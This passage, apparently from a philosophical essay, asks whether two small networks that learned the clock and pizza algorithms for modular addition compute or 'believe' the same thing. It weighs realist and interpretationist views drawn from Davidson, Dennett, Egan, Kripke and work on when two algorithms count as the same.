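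Someone who uses "what it computes" to mean only the function from inputs to answers will reject premise 4. If the phrase means the algorithm, the premise is nearly true by definition, and the argument depends on whether the networks' steps differ. The argument also assumes that the steps belong to the network and not just to a researcher's description of it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question a related assumption, that every network has one true decomposition into parts.

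### Two ways to believe that 3 + 4 = 7

Suppose one child works out 3 + 4 by counting up from 3, while another remembers that 3 + 3 = 6 and adds one. Both end up believing that 3 + 4 = 7. If every inner difference counted, their beliefs would differ. A person who counted this sum on their fingers at five and knew it by heart at ten would also hold a different belief at each age. And since no two brains work in exactly the same way, hardly any two people would share any belief.

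This is the grain objection, that realism seems to divide mental states too finely. Block quotes a similar thought about language from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Dummett held that if a Martian or a robot could use a human language as people do, one could credit it with the same implicit knowledge of meaning as a human speaker, however different its internal mechanisms were.

The objection doesn't affect the argument about the two networks, because that argument is about computation. It applies only if the realist also claims that belief depends on inner workings.

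The natural reply is that belief depends on less detailed inner structure than algorithms do. On Fodor's view, a belief involves an inner representation with a certain meaning. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the belief that whales are mammals, which is an occurrence of a mental representation with that meaning. The two children can share a belief in this sense even though they reached it in different ways.

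Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation (the inner state that carries the information) from its content (what the information is about). An algorithm is a series of operations on vehicles, while people usually identify beliefs by their content. In both addition networks, the neurons produce a state whose direction on each circle corresponds to the sum. A realist who attributed beliefs to the networks at all could therefore say that both believe the answer to 40 + 30 is 11.

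It is consistent to use a fine grain for algorithms and a coarse one for beliefs. Pylyshyn describes a similar range of options for theories that attribute rules to the mind. The weakest option is to claim only that the rules, taken together, predict what people do. A stronger option is to claim that each rule corresponds to something inside the person, so that a mind with 40 rules would differ from one with 30 even if both sets made the same predictions. A still stronger option is to claim that the symbols within each rule have inner counterparts too. Theorists need to make clear which of these claims they are making.

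But if beliefs don't depend on the algorithm, as this reply implies, then the clock and pizza algorithms are no evidence that beliefs depend on inner workings at all. Even a conclusive proof that the two networks add differently would support realism only about computation.

The realist also needs a way to decide which inner differences are coarse enough to matter. If only those that would change what the system says or does count, then behavior determines which inner structures are relevant, and the view becomes hard to distinguish from interpretationism.

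Pylyshyn does have an independent standard for algorithms. A basic operation can't contain further representational steps, and how it works can't vary with the person's beliefs and goals. Pylyshyn notes that red and yellow look orange when mixed whatever the viewer believes about color, whereas a speaker who hears that a conference is canceled will stay home. But this standard can't settle the grain of belief, because applying it requires already knowing when a person's beliefs have changed.

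Fodor and Block suggest different kinds of coarse structure, and these can conflict. A table of all the answers contains an entry for 3 + 4 = 7, while the clock network has no such entry and computes the 7 when given the problem. The table seems the better candidate for the belief if explicit representation is what matters, but the clock network seems better if richness of processing is. A follower of Fodor could object that a table entry doesn't stand in the right relation to anything else to count as a belief, but then the realist has to say what the right relation is.

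Even so, the reply is still realist about belief. If a belief requires any inner structure beyond what produces the right behavior, two systems could behave identically while only one of them had the belief, and an interpretationist has to deny that possibility.

### If the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

If the McGill group's strongest claim is right, and Models A and B run the same algorithm, then Premise 2 is false and the argument from these two networks fails.

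The general thesis still holds, because it doesn't depend on this example. As Buller points out, if there is one algorithm for a task, there are indefinitely many. A programmer could write one program that adds modulo 59 by looking up the answer in a table and another that adds the numbers and subtracts 59 if the total is 59 or more. We can tell without an experiment that the two programs would give the same answers by different methods.

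Losing the example would still matter, since those programs differ only because a programmer wrote them that way. The clock and the pizza seemed to show that training can produce the same kind of difference without a programmer. The other candidates are less convincing. Muşat's grid networks get many held-out sums wrong, so they don't satisfy premise 1, and nobody has worked out what Zhong and colleagues' noncircular networks do.

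The case for unification also relies on the realist assumption that a network's inner workings settle what it computes. If the answers alone settled this, the McGill researchers could have stopped once they knew that Models A and B were both always right. Instead, they examined the preactivations to find out whether the algorithms were the same.

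## The interpretationist reading: the best overall interpretation settles it

Interpretationists hold that the best overall interpretation of behavior decides what a system is doing or what a person believes. They do not object to the McGill researchers looking inside the networks. They disagree with the realist about whether a difference in the steps shows that the two networks are doing different things, or that two people who reason differently must believe different things. The fullest arguments for interpretationism come from Davidson and Dennett, who wrote mostly about people.

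### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) shares its title with a thought experiment in which an interpreter arrives among people whose language is completely unfamiliar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter can observe what the speakers do, what is around them and which sentences they hold true. The interpreter must work out both what they mean and what they believe from this evidence alone.

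Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the difficulty as a circle. Suppose a speaker says the same sentence whenever a rabbit runs past. The sentence could mean that there is a rabbit, or that there is a cat, if the speaker keeps mistaking rabbits for cats. The interpreter can't work out what the sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, or vice versa.

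Davidson addresses this problem with the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and mostly consistent. The sentence then probably means that there is a rabbit. The interpreter tests this reading against later utterances and keeps revising the meanings and beliefs together until they all fit. Any single guess can be wrong, but Davidson thinks nobody could interpret anyone without the principle.

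More than one interpretation will fit the same behavior equally well. Some philosophers concluded that beliefs aren't real on Davidson's view. Davidson replied that air can be at 0° Celsius and 32° Fahrenheit at once, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real. The two scales assign different numbers but capture the same relations.

To try the same exercise on an addition network, imagine an interpreter who sees 59 unfamiliar symbols and a complete table of the network's answers, and who guesses that the network adds. The symbol that leaves every other symbol unchanged must stand for 0. Any of the remaining 58 can stand for 1, and that choice fixes all the others. On the usual reading, three of the symbols stand for 40, 30 and 11. On a reading that doubles every number modulo 59, they stand for 21, 1 and 22, and 21 + 1 = 22 is also correct.

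All 58 readings describe the same full table, much as the two temperature scales describe the same weather. The same readings apply to Model A (the pizza) and Model B (the clock) because both networks produce that table.

*Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that Davidson's interpreter has too little data to succeed. The table of sums likewise contains too little information to single out one reading. The usual reading prevails because people use the symbol "40" for forty.

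### Three stances toward one network

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes two opposing pictures of belief. For a realist, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether they have a certain virus, while for an interpretationist it is more like asking whether they have talent or style. Dennett draws on both pictures, holding that belief is perfectly objective but that an observer can detect it only by using a certain strategy for predicting behavior. He calls this strategy the intentional stance and contrasts it with two others.

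| Stance | Basis for prediction | Dennett's example | The addition networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | What the thing consists of, and the laws of physics | A cook knows what happens to a pot left on the burner | Currents in the chip that runs the network |
| Design | What the thing's design is for, assuming it works properly | An alarm clock rings at the time on its dial | The network adds modulo 59, by the clock or the pizza |
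| Intentional | What a rational agent in its place would believe and want | A chess computer leaves a knight alone because taking it would cost a rook | The network wants to give the right sum and believes that it is 11 |

The design stance doesn't require a human designer, so it can apply to the clock and pizza algorithms even though nobody designed them. Dennett also applies it to hearts and flowers, and training can play the same role for a network as evolution does for a heart.

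The design stance can describe a system at more than one level. Most people predict an alarm clock's behavior from its dial, but someone who wants more detail can describe its gears without mentioning what they are made of. "It adds modulo 59" describes a network at the level of the dial, while the clock and pizza algorithms correspond to two different arrangements of gears.

The intentional stance adds nothing here because it gives the same predictions as the dial. Dennett jokingly describes a lectern as believing it is at the center of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that. Describing the addition networks in intentional terms would also give the same description for both.

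The internal mechanism matters when a system breaks. An alarm clock full of liquid helium can no longer be predicted from its dial, so one has to fall back on physics. Zhong and colleagues similarly disrupted Model A by leaving it only one of its circles. The description "it adds modulo 59" then predicted only a third of its answers, while the pizza description predicted which sums would fail.

An interpretationist can accept this result, and every other finding about the circuits, as a discovery about the mechanism, but denies that it changes what the intact network is rightly said to be doing. On this view, both models would still be adding modulo 59 even if someone conclusively proved that Model B uses the Clock algorithm and Model A uses the Pizza algorithm, or that both use the Pizza algorithm.

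Dennett has an answer to realists who might say the higher description is only a convenience for people who can't follow all the details. He imagines Martians who can predict human behavior particle by particle. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee every movement of the broker's fingers. But if they don't see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed something that is really there. Similarly, someone who predicted both networks' outputs by multiplying out all their weights could miss that a program that uses only their answers would run just as well with either.

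### When a pattern is real

The Martian story depends on a standard for what counts as really there, and Dennett (1991) gives one in *Real Patterns*. A pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. Dennett's examples are pictures made of 900 black or white dots, which take 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits.

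Addition passes this test easily. A list of a network's 3,481 answers takes about 20,500 bits, or nearly 6 bits per answer, while the rule fits on one line and has no exceptions.

Dennett also produced the bars in two ways. One program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, and added some noise. The other started with blurry clusters of dots and sharpened them by changing small groups of neighboring dots to the majority color in each group. Close inspection can reveal which program made which picture, because the second more often puts an edge slightly out of place. Dennett thinks it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both pictures as bars.

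This is Dennett's closest parallel to the clock and pizza algorithms. However, "can be rational" is a modest claim that depends on what one wants to know. Someone who studies picture-making programs or what transformers learn has good reason to care about the difference.

The higher pattern also remains when we know everything about the lower level. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a single rule. Every cell is visible, and one could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of them. One could predict every cell from the rule, but anyone who recognized the computer could predict its next move far more easily by thinking about chess. Researchers can likewise read every weight in the addition networks, and the short description still holds.

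### Two patterns in the same behavior

Dennett thinks Davidson's comparison with temperature understates how much interpretations can differ, because Celsius and Fahrenheit never lead to different predictions. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, whose interpretations of a woman named Ella agree in general but not in every detail. Each sometimes predicts wrongly, but each would make money in the long run by betting on Ella's behavior.

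Suppose Brown and Jones interpret Ella's beliefs differently, and Brown predicts that she will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown's prediction was correct, but Jones can count his own mistake among the errors that any interpretation makes and point to other predictions that Brown got wrong. There may be no further fact that makes one of them right about Ella's real beliefs. Dennett concludes that two conflicting patterns can be equally real.

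Dennett takes the same view of computation. In a footnote, he describes two people who agree about everything a device will do but interpret it as different Turing machines (idealized computers) because they disagree about which of its steps are errors. He says there is no answer to which machine it really is.

This kind of conflict requires noise. A perfect table of sums has none, so it allows only the harmless relabelings above. The formulas for the circuits do leave some noise. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the clock and pizza formulas both fit the logits fairly well, so both patterns might seem to be present, with nothing to favor one over the other.

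But another of Dennett's cases fits better. In it, Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates the noise, while Brown finds a further regularity in what Jones calls noise. Yip and colleagues did what Brown does when they traced much of the mismatch to weaker waves at twice the main frequency. With such a regularity found, the two formulas are no longer tied as rival interpretations, because a longer description explains why each fits as well as it does.

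### Mild realism is not fictionalism

If interpretation settles what people believe, beliefs might seem to be useful fictions. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage that encourages this reading. In it, Dennett describes an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, although people can hardly do without talking about them.

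In 1991 Dennett described his position as mild realism and compared beliefs to centers of gravity. Nobody can find an object's center of gravity by cutting it open, but engineers rely on it and their calculations work. He contrasted it with the center of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he had ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but it has no use in any science.

Mild realism is between stronger and weaker views. Fodor holds that the pattern in people's behavior must match a pattern of structures in the brain. Richard Rorty holds that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders, and Paul Churchland denies that there are beliefs at all. Dennett replies to Rorty that people can profit by betting on predictions based on beliefs and desires, whereas astrologers get rich only by selling their predictions. Whether the intentional stance works is an objective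 matter, even though each observer is free to adopt it or not.

By Dennett's standard, the networks do add, because the pattern of addition is in their answers whether or not anyone notices it. A fictionalist would instead say it is useful to talk as if they added.

### Egan's function-theoretic view

The philosopher Frances Egan also puts the function first in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017), but for different reasons. Egan argues that the core of many theories in cognitive science is a mathematical function that the system computes. For example, people can hold their eyes still in darkness for 20 seconds or more. One theory is that a network in the brainstem makes this possible by adding up eye-velocity signals to keep track of eye position. This operation is called integration, and mathematicians understood it long before anyone applied it to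 brains.

On Egan's account, a system adds if its physical states map onto numbers so that going into the state for n and then the state for m always causes it to go into the state for n + m. Pocket calculators and human brains both meet this condition, very probably with different algorithms. Egan regards "it computes addition" as literally true of both, and as a real explanation of what they can do, even when nobody knows the algorithm.

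The function also provides a standard of correctness. With one circle left, Model A still gave an answer to every pair of numbers. Two-thirds of those answers are mistakes because the network's function is addition, not because of anything in the weights. Egan makes the same point about a calculator dropped in water.

This supports the interpretationist's ranking of the levels only up to a point, because Egan also holds that a computational theory is incomplete until it specifies the algorithm and the hardware. The clock and the pizza would therefore belong to two different complete theories with the same core.

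Egan is closer to interpretationism about what inner states represent. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* treats claims about what a state represents as a gloss, an informal description that theorists choose for their purposes. When a frog snaps at a fly, a theorist can say the frog's inner state represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing, depending on what the theorist wants to explain. By the same reasoning, a researcher who says a point on a network's circle stands for the number 40 is choosing a helpful description of a causal process.

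In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir doubts that Egan can exclude the function itself from the gloss. He considers an electrical gate whose output is high when at least one of its two inputs is high. If high means "true", the gate computes OR. If low means "true", the same gate computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low.

Suppose the gate helps control a robot arm with pressure sensors on its left and right sides. In one setup, a high input signals pressure and OR explains what the arm does, while in another, a low input signals pressure and AND explains it. The gate is physically the same in both, so something outside it must determine which function it computes. Shagrir argues that this depends on what the inputs and outputs represent. If that is right, and representation is a gloss, then the function is partly a gloss too, and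 even the claim that a system adds depends more on interpretation than Egan wants.

### The puppet from Mars

The main objection to interpretationism is that a system could behave correctly and still have the wrong internal workings. In 1983, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a human body that has no brain and whose movements are all controlled by a computer from Mars. The computer has an enormous but finite list of instructions for what a typical human would do, given any past history and any current stimulation, so the body behaves like a human in every circumstance. Peacocke concludes that it has no beliefs or desires and is only a marionette. The case resembles Block's lookup machine, except that the list is also outside the body.

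One reply is to consider what the system would do as well as what it has done. This excludes a recording that happens to make sense in one conversation, or a network that gets only the tested sums right. But Peacocke designed the puppet so that this reply would not exclude it, since its list covers everything a human would do. The reply does not exclude a complete table of the 3,481 sums either.

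An interpretationist could also agree that the body has no beliefs, on the grounds that it is only part of the system that produces the behavior. If there is a believer, it would be the body and the computer together. This answers the worry about remote control but not the one about the list.

Another reply lets facts about a system's internal structure constrain the interpretation. Dennett's version starts from a thermostat. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat in particular. As engineers give it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it fits fewer other roles, and its internal structure has to become far more complex.

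Dennett adds that the required complexity tends to explode as the behavior becomes more varied. A brain is finite and fast, so it must represent things compactly. By this reasoning, nobody could build Peacocke's list, and anything that behaved like a human would need more suitable internal workings. Behavior still settles what the system believes, because the limits on its internal workings come from what it takes to produce the behavior.

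Dennett's constraint doesn't exclude a lookup table for addition modulo 59, because the networks are large enough to store the complete table. So on the interpretationist reading, the table, the clock and the pizza all count as adding. A realist will object that a table looks answers up and doesn't add. The interpretationist can reply that "adds" describes what the three systems have in common, and that lookup, like the clock and the pizza, is a mechanism for doing it.

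A stronger version of the reply adds a separate condition on the system's internals. For example, it might say that no system has beliefs if its responses come from a stored list or an outside controller, however well it behaves. This directly rules out the puppet, but it gives up the interpretationist's claim that systems with identical behavior must have the same beliefs.

Interpretationism would still be distinctive, because the interpreter would choose among readings by how well they make sense of the whole, and no single belief would need its own counterpart in the brain. It would therefore differ from Fodor's realism, but it would be much harder to distinguish from the modest realism that requires only coarse inner structure for belief.

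The stronger condition still wouldn't distinguish the clock from the pizza, since both networks calculate their answers and neither has an outside controller. A condition strict enough to distinguish them would face the grain objection, because it would probably also distinguish the two children who work out 3 + 4 in different ways.

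## Whether the networks' behavior is identical

Realists cite Model A (the pizza) and Model B (the clock) as systems that behave alike but work differently. Interpretationists reply that systems that behave alike should get the same description. Both sides assume that the two networks behave alike, but whether they do depends on what counts as behavior. The networks give identical answers, but they score the candidate answers differently and respond differently to damage.

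### The table of answers

Both networks answer all 3,481 pairs correctly, and most users would see only those answers. Evidence about what a system does is rarely this complete, as a 1982 puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke illustrates.

Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. He invents an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both addition and quus. Kripke asks what makes it true that the person meant addition all along, and so should answer 125 to 68 + 57 instead of 5. The person's answer to that question could rule out quus, but there are infinitely many numbers, so some other odd rule would still fit all the answers so far.

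No such rule could go undetected in these networks, because each input has only 59 possible values. A version of quus for modulus 59 would differ from addition on 228 of the 3,481 pairs, and anyone can run those pairs and check. Training is closer to Kripke's situation, because Zhong and colleagues trained on about 2,785 pairs, and a vast number of tables agree with addition on those pairs but not on the other 696. A network that has only memorized its training examples produces one of those tables, and running the remaining pairs reveals its errors.

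Kripke also asked what makes an answer right or wrong, and we can't answer that from a record of what a network does. But the full table settles which function the network computes, apart from the relabelings of the symbols discussed earlier. Only the procedure, clock or pizza, is still in doubt, and more evidence of the same kind can't help because the table already covers all 3,481 pairs. Kripke's questioner, by contrast, can always ask for another sum.

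### The scores behind the answers

Each network also scores every candidate for each pair, for a total of 205,379 scores. The two algorithms predict different scores. Comparing idealized versions of both, which use Model A's main frequencies (17, 3 and 44) with equal weight, shows how much the predictions differ.

The sums 35 + 35 and 48 + 22 are both 70, which is 11 modulo 59. For both pairs, the clock algorithm gives 11 a score of 1 on each of three circles, for a total of 3. The pizza algorithm multiplies each circle's contribution by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. For 35 + 35, the difference is 0 and all three factors are 1. For 48 + 22, the difference is 26 and the factors are about 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34.

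| Sum | Algorithm | Score of 11 | Highest wrong score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 + 35 | Clock | 3.000 | 1.936 | 1.064 |
| 35 + 35 | Pizza | 3.000 | 1.936 | 1.064 |
| 48 + 22 | Clock | 3.000 | 1.936 | 1.064 |
| 48 + 22 | Pizza | 0.896 | 0.822 | 0.074 |

Among the wrong answers, 31 and 50 score highest. They tie in every row because they are both 20 places from the correct answer, 11, in opposite directions. At frequency 3 they are next to 11 on the circle, and for 48 + 22 that circle has the most weight in the pizza network.

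The pizza's margin for 48 + 22 is about one-fourteenth of the clock's, but its answer is still right. These inputs differ by 26, which is the worst case for these three frequencies. The right answer gets the highest score on every circle, and none of the factors multiplying those scores is negative, so in exact arithmetic the right answer always has the highest total.

Whether the scores count as behavior depends partly on how people use the network. If it always gives the highest-scoring candidate, users don't see the margin. But a network can instead draw its answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. In the standard conversion, the odds between two candidates grow exponentially with the gap between their scores. If all the scores were ten times those in the table, the odds of 11 against 31 for 48 + 22 would be about 42,000 to 1 in the clock but only about 2 to 1 in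 the pizza, so a user would soon notice the difference.

In practice, training can make the scores so large that this hardly matters. The pizza network without attention that Zhong and colleagues analyzed had an average loss of about 0.0000006. If it sampled its answers from its output probabilities, it would get about one in 1.6 million wrong.

Counting every score as behavior also separates networks that may share an algorithm. Sager and colleagues compared networks that had the same training data and learning rule and differed only in their random starting weights. They conclude that these networks all learned the same algorithm, but the correlation between their logits was only about 0.45. The size of the margin isn't a reliable sign of the algorithm either. In the same study, the average margin was 5.02 with ordinary training and 0.54 with a learning rule called deep feedback control,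 though the researchers consider the learned algorithm the same in both cases.

Hardly any two trained networks would behave identically if that required them to match in every score. This resembles the grain objection to realism, except that here one can divide behavior too finely. The clock and the pizza differ in a pattern in the scores, namely whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs.

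### Telling the networks apart from outside

An observer can look for this pattern without examining the networks' internals. Distance irrelevance, which is computed only from the correct answer's score for each input pair, was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. The observer can therefore often tell from the scores which kind of network produced them.

Even the probabilities would be nearly enough. Adding the same constant to all 59 scores for a pair doesn't change the probabilities, so an observer couldn't detect that constant from them. But in both the clock and the pizza formulas, the scores for each pair average zero. The observer could recover the scores that the formulas describe by taking the logarithms of a pair's probabilities and subtracting the average logarithm from each.

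Gradient symmetricity, the other metric from Zhong and colleagues, does require access to the network's internals, because it depends on the effect of small changes to the embeddings. A user can enter only the 59 numbers, each with a fixed embedding, and so cannot enter an embedding slightly different from that of 40, for example.

Sager and colleagues used a second test that needs only a network's output scores (logits). They fitted clock waves to the logits and checked whether adding the pizza formula improved the fit. For artificial logits made from the pizza formula, the share of variation explained rose by 19 percentage points. For their trained networks it rose by at most 0.12 points, close to the 0.1 points they got from random noise. This test is better than checking which formula fits better, because the two formulas overlap so much.

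These tests can still mislead. Yip and colleagues found weaker waves at twice the main frequency that made a pizza network's scores look like a clock's. In the worked example, if these extra waves have 0.3 times the weight of the main ones, the pizza's score for the right answer falls from 3.00 to 2.10 for 35 + 35 and rises from 0.90 to 1.56 for 48 + 22. The margins become 0.75 and 0.38, so the first is about twice the second instead of 14 times.

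A careful observer could still detect the pizza algorithm here. Its factor has a sharp corner where the inputs are opposite, and a smooth wave can't cancel a corner, so no weight for the extra waves completely removes the dependence on the difference between the inputs. But real scores also contain other irregularities, so a fixed cutoff could put such a network in the wrong group.

High distance irrelevance is also better evidence against a pizza than for a clock, because networks that receive the two embeddings side by side have high values too, and not all of them are clearly clocks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* suggests that both metrics measure how much each neuron's two phases differ. If so, the metrics place networks on a continuous scale, and "clock" and "pizza" describe its two ends.

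A more basic limit is that outputs alone cannot show which algorithm produced them. A lookup table of all 205,379 of Model A's scores would have exactly the same distance irrelevance as Model A and would give the same results on every other test of outputs, without averaging points or doubling angles. An observer can infer the pizza algorithm from the scores only by knowing what small transformers tend to learn, which researchers learned by examining their internals.

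If the scores count as behavior, an interpretationist can describe Models A and B differently and still hold that behavior determines which description is correct. A realist can then no longer use the pair as an example of identical behavior with different workings, but can use Model A and its stored table instead, since they match in every score.

### Damage and noise

The two networks' answers do differ once someone interferes with the networks, as when Zhong and colleagues left each one only one circle. Noise could have a similar effect, because it can turn a small margin into a wrong answer. If we add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each of the idealized scores for 48 + 22, the wrong answer 31 would overtake the correct answer 11 about 40% of the time in the pizza, but only about once in 12,000 times in the clock. For 35 + 35, the two algorithms would be equally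 reliable. With noise, the pizza should therefore make most of its mistakes on pairs with small margins, while the clock should make them equally often on all pairs.

Researchers have tested how networks like these respond to noise and damage, but not in a way that checks this prediction. An appendix to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes a test on a single network without attention, trained to add modulo 91. The researchers multiplied the weights of a group of neurons by random factors. The loss stayed stable even when a typical factor raised a weight by about 25% or lowered it by about 20%. They also deleted neurons at random. Two of the groups had only four neurons each, and deleting all four barely affected accuracy.

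This suggests that such networks have considerable slack, but one network can't show how slack varies with the algorithm. In 2026, Sager and colleagues ran a larger comparison, again on networks without attention, this time with p = 31. They trained some networks normally and others with what they call credit equalization, which adjusts the learning signals so that every neuron in the first hidden layer receives an equally strong one. The normally trained networks relied on the equivalent of about 154 of that layer's 256 neurons, and the equalized ones on about 254.

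| Test | Ordinary | Equalized |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy while deleting up to 80% of neurons at random | 67% | 77% |
| The same, deleting the neurons with the largest outgoing weights first | 33% | 58% |
| Neurons deleted before accuracy fell below 50%, most damaging first | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons deleted with accuracy still above 90%, smallest outgoing weights first | 62% | 20% |

The equalized networks withstood most kinds of damage better. The ordinary networks did better only in the last test, because many of their neurons did almost nothing and could be removed without hurting performance.

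The comparison is slightly uneven because the equalized networks started with lower accuracy on held-back pairs (97.6% against 99.8%). But the researchers found a similar contrast in networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, where both kinds started at 99.8%. When they deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping accuracy at 95%, the ordinary networks needed between 33 and 98 neurons, and the equalized ones between 138 and 229.

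If Sager and colleagues are right that all these networks use the same algorithm, how much damage a network can take is poor evidence of which algorithm it runs, because that depends heavily on how the network distributes the computation across its neurons. The pattern of errors is more informative. With only one circle left, Model A failed on the sums where the pizza formula predicted failure. This pointed to the pizza algorithm, and it would not have shown up in a simple count of errors.

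### Whether a response to damage is behavior

There are good reasons to treat these experiments as tests of mechanism. A researcher has to edit the network's embedding table to isolate a circle. The stored table of Model A's scores has no circles, so nobody could damage it in the same way and compare the results. A damaged network also has different weights, so one could say that it is a different system and that its outputs don't show how the intact network behaves.

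Still, anyone can observe the answers a damaged network gives. Interpretationists count what a system would do as well as what it has done, and it isn't obvious why they should leave out what it would do if part of it failed.

One reasonable option is to count as behavior only what a network does under the conditions in which it normally runs. Suppose the only available chips rounded every number so coarsely that the scores became noisy. Users of a pizza network might then notice that it fails on 48 + 22 more often than on 35 + 35, even if they knew nothing about embeddings. Those errors would count as ordinary behavior. Circle isolation would not, because it happens only when a researcher does it deliberately.

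An interpretationist needs some line of this kind. If behavior included what would happen after every possible change to every part, it would include the network's whole causal organization. Two systems could then behave identically only if their parts were organized in the same way, and realists and interpretationists would have nothing to disagree about.

It is harder to decide whether learning counts as behavior. Retraining changes a network's weights, as damage does, but it does so through outside examples. How quickly a person learns a new skill clearly counts as behavior. Sager and colleagues retrained their addition networks to subtract. The ordinary networks took 640 epochs on average to reach 90% accuracy, and the equalized ones took 1,540, slightly more than the 1,410 a new network needed.

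Much of the ordinary networks' advantage came from neurons they barely used. When the researchers removed those neurons, accuracy on addition didn't change, but learning to subtract took 1,204 epochs instead of 652. An observer could measure this difference in learning speed without looking inside either network. An interpretationist who counts it as behavior would have to say that two networks can behave differently even when they give the same answers by the same algorithm.

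## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

Sager and colleagues hold that their networks share an algorithm despite different scores and learning speeds. The McGill group counts the clock and the pizza as one algorithm, while Zhong and colleagues count them as two. Part of this disagreement is about how finely to divide algorithms, and measurements can't resolve that part until someone defines "the same algorithm."

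### Why there may be no general answer

People usually think of an algorithm as more abstract than a program, since programs in different languages can carry out the same algorithm. A natural definition of an algorithm is therefore a class of equivalent programs. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of this equivalence, but *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that there isn't one.

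One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. The usual version replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. From 48 and 18 it goes to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, and stops because 6 divides 12. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it goes from 48 and 18 to 30 and 18, then to 12 and 18, 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6. Another version replaces the larger number with its distance from the nearest multiple of the smaller. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, so this version goes straight to 18 and 6.

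Mathematicians call all of these Euclid's algorithm, although the intermediate numbers differ. Under Buller's definition of strong equivalence, which requires matching intermediate states, they would be different procedures. Describing them at a lower level doesn't settle whether they are the same. On a simple machine that writes 5 as five marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the first two versions can become the same program.

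The answer also depends on why someone is asking. Suppose one program uses the output of another. It can store the whole output, which takes memory, or recompute each character as needed, which takes time. Someone short of memory has good reason to count these as two algorithms, while someone with plenty of memory and time may see only an implementation detail.

Gurevich and Huggins expressed a similar doubt in 1998 in the title of their paper, *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2006), Noson Yanofsky defines when two programs count as the same algorithm. The definition falls between treating every program as its own algorithm and treating all programs for a task as the same one. But Yanofsky concedes that whether two programs are essentially the same is a subjective decision.

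Even one person with one purpose can have trouble deciding whether two algorithms are the same, because if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting one paper at a time, and merging the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack has one paper and insertion sort if a single stack holds all the papers. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to change the algorithm, yet enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

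A similar chain runs from the pizza's scores to the clock's, using a large group of the simple neurons described earlier. Each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b. If the two waves have the same phase in every neuron, the group produces the pizza's scores. If the gap between the phases instead varies evenly from neuron to neuron, up to some limit in either direction, the right answer's score on one circle changes as follows.

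| Largest phase gap | Score for identical inputs | Score for opposite inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 45° | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| 90° | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 135° | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 180° | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When the gap reaches 180°, the score no longer depends on the difference between the inputs, just as in the clock algorithm, but no single small increase in the gap looks like a change of algorithm.

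These examples count against the idea that "algorithm" has one correct definition that would settle the dispute. They don't prove that the clock and the pizza are the same, because two things can differ even when there is no exact boundary between them. A heap of sand is different from a single grain, though nobody can say how many grains make a heap.

### A test that compares implementations

In March 2026, Sun and Toneva proposed a testable definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. In their terms, an interpretation is an algorithmic description of a network, and an implementation is any network that fits that description. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

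Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate the answer from samples:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task.
2. Run the networks on the same inputs and record their internal activity.
3. Measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activity into another's, in both directions.
4. Check whether the first network is closer to its own variant than to the second network, and do the same starting from the second.
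5. Repeat this with many variants.

If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. If they don't, each should be closer to its own variant nearly always. Sun and Toneva turn these frequencies, p₁ and p₂, into a score they call congruity:

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

Congruity is 1 when both frequencies are 0.5, 0.2 when both are 0.9, and 0 when both are 1. The method doesn't require knowing either network's algorithm.

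They first tried it on networks whose algorithms they had chosen themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts match.

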